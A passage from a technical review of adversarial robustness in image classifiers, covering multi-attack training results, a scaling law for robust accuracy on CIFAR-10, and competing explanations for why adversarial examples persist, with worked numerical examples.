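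Newer methods have the same problem. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, tested CIFAR-100 networks against l-infinity attacks and against ACE, an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image:

| Training method | l-infinity | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP (mixed attacks) | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG (mixed attacks) | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Models trained with RAMP resist l-infinity attacks as well as models trained on those attacks alone, but they have almost no resistance to colour changes. MNG has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

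Xie and colleagues use the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image to explain why resisting small-norm attacks conflicts with resisting colour attacks. To tell classes apart, a network has to respond to changes along some direction u in the image, which they write as g · u ≥ C. Resisting small-norm attacks requires g to be small, while resisting colour attacks requires it to have no component along the colour directions. If u lies partly along those directions, a g with no colour component has to be larger to satisfy g · u ≥ C, which makes the network more vulnerable to small-norm attacks.

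If u = (0.8, 0.6), the first axis is colour, and C = 1, then the shortest gradient that satisfies the condition is u, with length 1. If the network must also ignore colour, the shortest gradient is (0, 1.67), with length 1.67, so a small l2 attack raises the loss by 67% more than in the first case. The argument covers only very small perturbations, so it explains why the two goals conflict but not why accuracy falls as far as 2.9%.

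TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict. It predicts the type of attack from an image's frequency pattern, then sends the image through a branch of the network trained against that type. Its accuracy is more even across attack types, but its l-infinity accuracy is only about half of RAMP's. A natural adaptive attack would be to alter the image so that it is sent to the wrong branch.

Adversarial training also has mixed effects on accuracy when images have ordinary damage, such as fog. On 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three l-infinity-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of damage. In their comparison, the best l-infinity network averaged 82.8% and the best l2 network 88.2%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary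 one.

### A scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested how far larger networks and more images could raise the CIFAR-10 score. Their 238 training runs used WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. They also varied image quality, which they measured with FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect match. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65.

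They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. For a network with N parameters, trained on D synthetic images of perfect quality, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains however large they get. Worse images raise this floor, which the formula multiplies by (1 + FID)^0.16. They also shrink the 9.89, by a factor of (1 + FID)^−0.28. A straight line converts loss to accuracy:

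accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

At the floor of 0.48 the accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%.

The law predicts robust accuracy well near the data used to fit it. The record network of 2024 has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Given these figures and an FID of 1.65, the law predicts 73.6%. The network scored 73.7% under AutoAttack, which usually gives scores about a point lower than the PGD test used for the fit.

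It also showed that earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large for their datasets. A network less than a third the size of the 70.7% network reached 71.6% with the same computing budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics cards. That is about 700 million times the computation they used to set their own record.

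### Images that no longer fit their labels

"Human level" in that estimate is about 90%. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, as did GPT-4. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5%, compared with 85.3% for GPT-4.

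Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had added something like a bird or a dog to the picture. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%.

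So a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes an image's true label, though it is meant to be too small to do so. The exact share is uncertain because the panel was only three colleagues, who also mislabelled some of the unaltered images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they got about 11% of the originals wrong, which would account for roughly three of the ten points that people lose.

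Attacks used in training can also produce images that no longer clearly match their labels. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image was still labeled "horse" in training.

People and a robust network can make the same mistake without necessarily seeing images in the same way. Reznik and colleagues compared their judgments on ImageNet. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of four robust classifiers to choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Each of the original four agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, but this is weaker evidence because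 exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given answer, so the four must average 50%.

### Does the extrapolation hold?

The 90% plateau assumes perfect synthetic images, which nobody has. At an FID of 1.65, the floor rises to 0.56 and the plateau drops to 84%. The six-point difference comes from extrapolating the fitted effect of image quality beyond the best images in the experiment.

The existence of a plateau is also partly an assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to similar data and concluded that they broadly agree, but two include a floor on the loss and the third is a plain power law without one. For a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ operations, less than four orders of magnitude beyond the record network, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, and the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. On the conversion line, these losses correspond to accuracies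 of 88%, 80% and 79%.

The figure of 10³⁰ operations is even less certain, because the curve is almost flat there and a slightly different floor would change the figure by orders of magnitude. With perfect images and the published constants, the law gives 87.4% at 10²⁷ operations and 88.7% at 10³⁰, and it never reaches 90.5%.

Image quality matters more than that number suggests. By the same formula, reaching 80% would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations with today's best generator and about 6 × 10²¹ with perfect images, which are nearly 5,000 times and four times as many as the record network used.

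The 2025 transformer is the only later result that tests the law, and it did better than predicted. It has 302 million parameters and trained for the equivalent of 500 million images with an FID of about 1.8. The formula predicts 73.1%, even if repeated images count as new ones, but the transformer scored 75.0% under the stricter AutoAttack test. This doesn't refute the law, which describes WideResNets trained with β = 5, because the transformer has a different architecture and was trained with β = 3. But it suggests that a better architecture can shift the curve, as Bartoldson and colleagues expected.

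The best score on the leaderboard hasn't improved since 2024, which would fit slow growth towards a plateau. But Bunzel points out that the leaderboard's newest model also dates from 2024, so the score may have stalled because no newer models have been entered. The best network is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau, too far away to show whether the plateau exists.

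## Why do adversarial examples persist?

After more than a decade of work, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets a quarter of the test images wrong under an attack budget of 8/255. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in how networks compute or in the data.

### Many small effects

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity, because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. They argue that deep networks behave much like linear models because engineers choose nearly linear units, such as ReLUs, to make training easier. If networks trained on the same task also learn similar weights, this would explain why an adversarial example made for one network can fool another.

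The success of FGSM supports this account. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, a single FGSM step did about two thirds as much damage as 20 steps of PGD.

Other evidence counts against the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into many small regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is a little strong, because the slope may change only slightly from one region to the next.

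High dimension and linearity also aren't enough by themselves to make a classifier fragile. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which the values of a CIFAR-sized image are either all close to +1 (white) or all close to −1 (black). A linear classifier that averages the values can withstand any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.9. The attacker's total effect grows with the number of values, but so does the evidence for the correct class. A linear classifier is fragile when each value carries only a little evidence compared with ε.

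*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Many slight changes to unrelated features can then add up to a false signal for another one.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

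Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task with one input that strongly predicts the label and many that weakly predict it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is a normal variable with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak input barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An l-infinity attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak input towards the wrong class, which moves the average's mean to −0.03y and cuts accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't flip a value of 1 to −1.

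No clever combination of the inputs avoids the conflict. After the attack, a +1 input whose x₁ is correct looks exactly like an unaltered −1 input whose x₁ is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so getting the unaltered one right means getting the attacked one wrong. Inputs with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most

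0.95δ / 0.05 = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%, and at 95%, robust accuracy can also be 95%. More data doesn't raise these limits, because they come from the distribution.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that attacks like this don't produce proper adversarial examples. In the example above, once the average has moved to −0.03, the weak inputs favour the label −1 by about 66 million to 1, while x₁ favours +1 by only 19 to 1. Somebody who knew the true distribution would also answer −1, so the attacker has arguably changed the correct answer.

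*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes in the standard datasets are rarely close together. But this separation shows only that some function classifies those particular images robustly, not that a network could learn one that also works on new images. Two random draws from the task above typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 values, far more than the attacker's 0.06, yet the theorem still holds. The paper says that its results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

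Experiments on real images are consistent with the theorem but don't prove that it applies to them. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on only a few MNIST images, but lowered it on the full datasets. One would expect this if ordinary networks need a lot of data to learn weak patterns that robust networks have to ignore.

### Training on labels that look wrong

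In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y · f(x), and its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made each term as small as the budget allows. In the example above, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak inputs starts higher, at 0.95, but falls to −0.95. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like this useful but non-robust, and ordinary training does not discourage a model from using it.

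Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same late-layer representation as x. They labelled the result with x's class and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the representation of a normally trained network. These are the accuracies on the real test set, with l2 budgets:

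| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the right images can therefore produce a fairly robust network, so the training method can't be the only cause of fragility. However, making those images required a network that was already robust.

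The second experiment did the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new label, then added a perturbation of l2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that label. To a person, the resulting images look normal but mislabeled. A new network trained on these images, with the new labels chosen at random, predicted the true label for 63.3% of the unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%.

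In a stricter version, each class received the next class's label, so every dog was labeled a frog. A network that learned the features a person can see in these pictures would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero by the true labels. The new network scored 43.7% by the true labels and 16.2% by the shifted ones. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, the scores were 5.8% by the true labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones.

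So the perturbations that PGD finds on ordinary networks contain patterns that help classify real photographs. Other networks may learn the same patterns, which could explain why attacks transfer between networks. Among the five architectures tested, those that scored higher after training on the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks built on the original network.

### Bugs as well as features

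In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also added faint traces of patterns that people can see. A linear model restricted to robust features and trained on the randomly relabelled images scored 23.5% on the real test set, so such traces may explain a good part of the 63.3% result. With the shifted labels, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result is the stronger evidence.

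Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He changed PGD so that each perturbation fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. With a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels had an accuracy of 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones.

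Memorising wrong labels can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 black and white images, 10% of them mislabelled, until it fitted nearly all the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then fooled it on almost every test image, though a classifier exists that withstands perturbations of 0.9. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

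In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original team of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can also be bugs. But they claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns will remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, which strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and useful patterns.

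It is less clear how strongly networks prefer fragile patterns. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with ordinary l-infinity PGD, the new network scored 23.7% by the true labels and 40.4% by the shifted ones, so the visible content had more influence. With l2 attacks, the scores were closer, at 33.2% by the true labels and 27.3% by the shifted ones.

The experiments count against the idea that overfitting fully explains adversarial examples. According to Ilyas and colleagues, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes adversarial examples to overfitting, with a decision boundary close to the data. But patterns that a network learned only by overfitting wouldn't help a second network classify new images.

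### More data for the same task

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points, θ and −θ, with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 input values, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise has standard deviation 5. One labelled example, multiplied by its label, already makes a good set of weights. On new examples from the +1 class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 10,000 are misclassified. Each weight is mostly noise, which nearly cancels out on clean examples, but an l-infinity attacker can exploit every noisy weight. With ε = 0.5, the attacker lowers the score by about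 20,300, so nearly every example is misclassified.

Averaging 25 labelled examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,800. The remaining 4,200 is nearly six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier gets almost no examples wrong. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in d dimensions, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows like ε²√d for robust accuracy, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

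The result depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, thresholding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black-and-white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Since then, adding synthetic training images has greatly improved robustness, which also supports the explanation that robust networks need more data. But this doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks still have lower clean accuracy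 than ordinary ones, even when trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### What changes in a robust representation

Adversarial training also changes what a representation contains. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until its representation matched that of a photograph. The result resembled the photograph when the network was robust, but not when it was ordinary. Networks trained on these reconstructions scored 84.1% on real test images when the reconstructions came from the robust network and 45.6% when they came from the ordinary one.

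Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel and found that it followed edges and other visible structure in robust networks but looked like noise in ordinary ones. When they attacked robust networks with perturbations far larger than those used in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class.

This fits the idea that robust networks rely less on fragile patterns. In an ordinary network, small pixel changes can give an image a completely different representation, so an image can match another's representation without looking like it. A robust network's representation changes much less under small perturbations, so matching another image's representation takes changes that a person can see.

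### How many images does a network call a cat?

According to another group of theories, every classifier's decision boundary in a high-dimensional space must pass close to most inputs. Schmidt and colleagues object that one such limit on robustness would apply to human vision too, so it can't explain why people recognise images that fool networks. Salvatore and colleagues propose a version that depends on the network. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

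To sample this set, they start from random noise, repeatedly step in the direction that raises the probability of the class, clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples and measure their dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

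If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If two directions have variances of 4 and 1, it is 25/17, or about 1.5.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), so the second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions and 0.14% further in 500. With limited samples, this measure underestimates high dimensions.

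| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues' headline comparison is between 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072 and about 20 for natural images. The two figures come from different measures, but the gap is very large on either measure.

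To connect dimension with fragility, they model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, and each of the D − d missing directions adds that much. The second term is the distance left over in the other directions if the image lies outside the ellipsoid.

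Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 11 for one with all 3,072 dimensions, though the paper reports about 50 for the second. The distance falls sharply, as the theory requires. However, a squared distance of 11 is a distance of 3.3, nearly twice the length of the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not how small adversarial perturbations are.

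The theory predicts that robust networks have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from other images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average squared distance from random noise rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Even in the most robust networks, most samples looked like noise to people. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, and those classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

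This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes fragility, and the sampling method may produce part of it. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep that ratio. After a long search, the samples have moved far from the noise and can become more alike. The measured dimension and the distance may therefore both partly reflect how easily gradient steps can fool the network.

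The 0.9 threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often give real photographs a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones give the photographs they classify correctly only 60–70%. For a robust network, the set therefore leaves out many real pictures of the class. The comparison with people is also indirect, because people would recognise many images that are not in a dataset of photographs, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise in every pixel.

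Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network is a counterexample to a simple link between dimension and robustness. It has 43% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can evidently become considerably more robust while its sets stay very high-dimensional. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so adversarial training may reduce dimension and fragility separately.

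### What the explanations predict for training

Most of these explanations can be true together. Tsipras and colleagues' example is itself linear, with thousands of weak inputs adding up to one strong signal. Ilyas and colleagues note that a learner that ignores fragile patterns gets less information from each image, so it should need more images. Salvatore and colleagues doubt that ignoring particular features could explain why the whole set shrinks. But a network that ignores thousands of weak signals can become confident only through the few that remain, which might shrink the set.

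Explanations differ most on whether a robust classifier can also be accurate on clean inputs. Schmidt and colleagues give an example where it can, given enough data, while Tsipras and colleagues give one where it can't, however much data is available.

The explanations also lead to different expectations for training on perturbed inputs and on perturbed activations:

| Explanation | Perturbed inputs | Perturbed activations |
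|---|---|---|
| Small effects add up | Training should reduce the weight on weak inputs | Earlier layers can still add up small input changes |
| Too little data | Robustness should keep improving with new images | New perturbations of the same images are a poor substitute for new images |
| Accuracy conflicts with robustness | Some loss of clean accuracy is permanent | The loss depends on which signals the perturbation can reverse |
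| Useful but fragile patterns | Training removes the patterns that the chosen norm can reverse | Later layers can't separate fragile evidence from robust evidence once an earlier layer has combined them |
| Oversized sets of accepted images | Training near photographs may leave distant images accepted | Training near real activations may leave distant ones accepted |

These are inferences from the theories, and there is little evidence on activations. Latent adversarial training also updates the earlier layers, so it could change which patterns they pass on. In Casper and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, perturbing activations near the output improved robustness to unseen distortions more than perturbing pixels did. Nothing in the table would lead us to expect this.

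In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared perturbing the input with perturbing hidden layers during training. When hidden activations had no upper limit, the networks responded to hidden-layer perturbations by enlarging their activations, so perturbing the input usually worked better. Enlarging activations doesn't help against rotations, which move a large vector further than a small one. But training with rotations improved accuracy on ordinary test images much less than perturbing the input did. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbing hidden layers worked best, but their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded.
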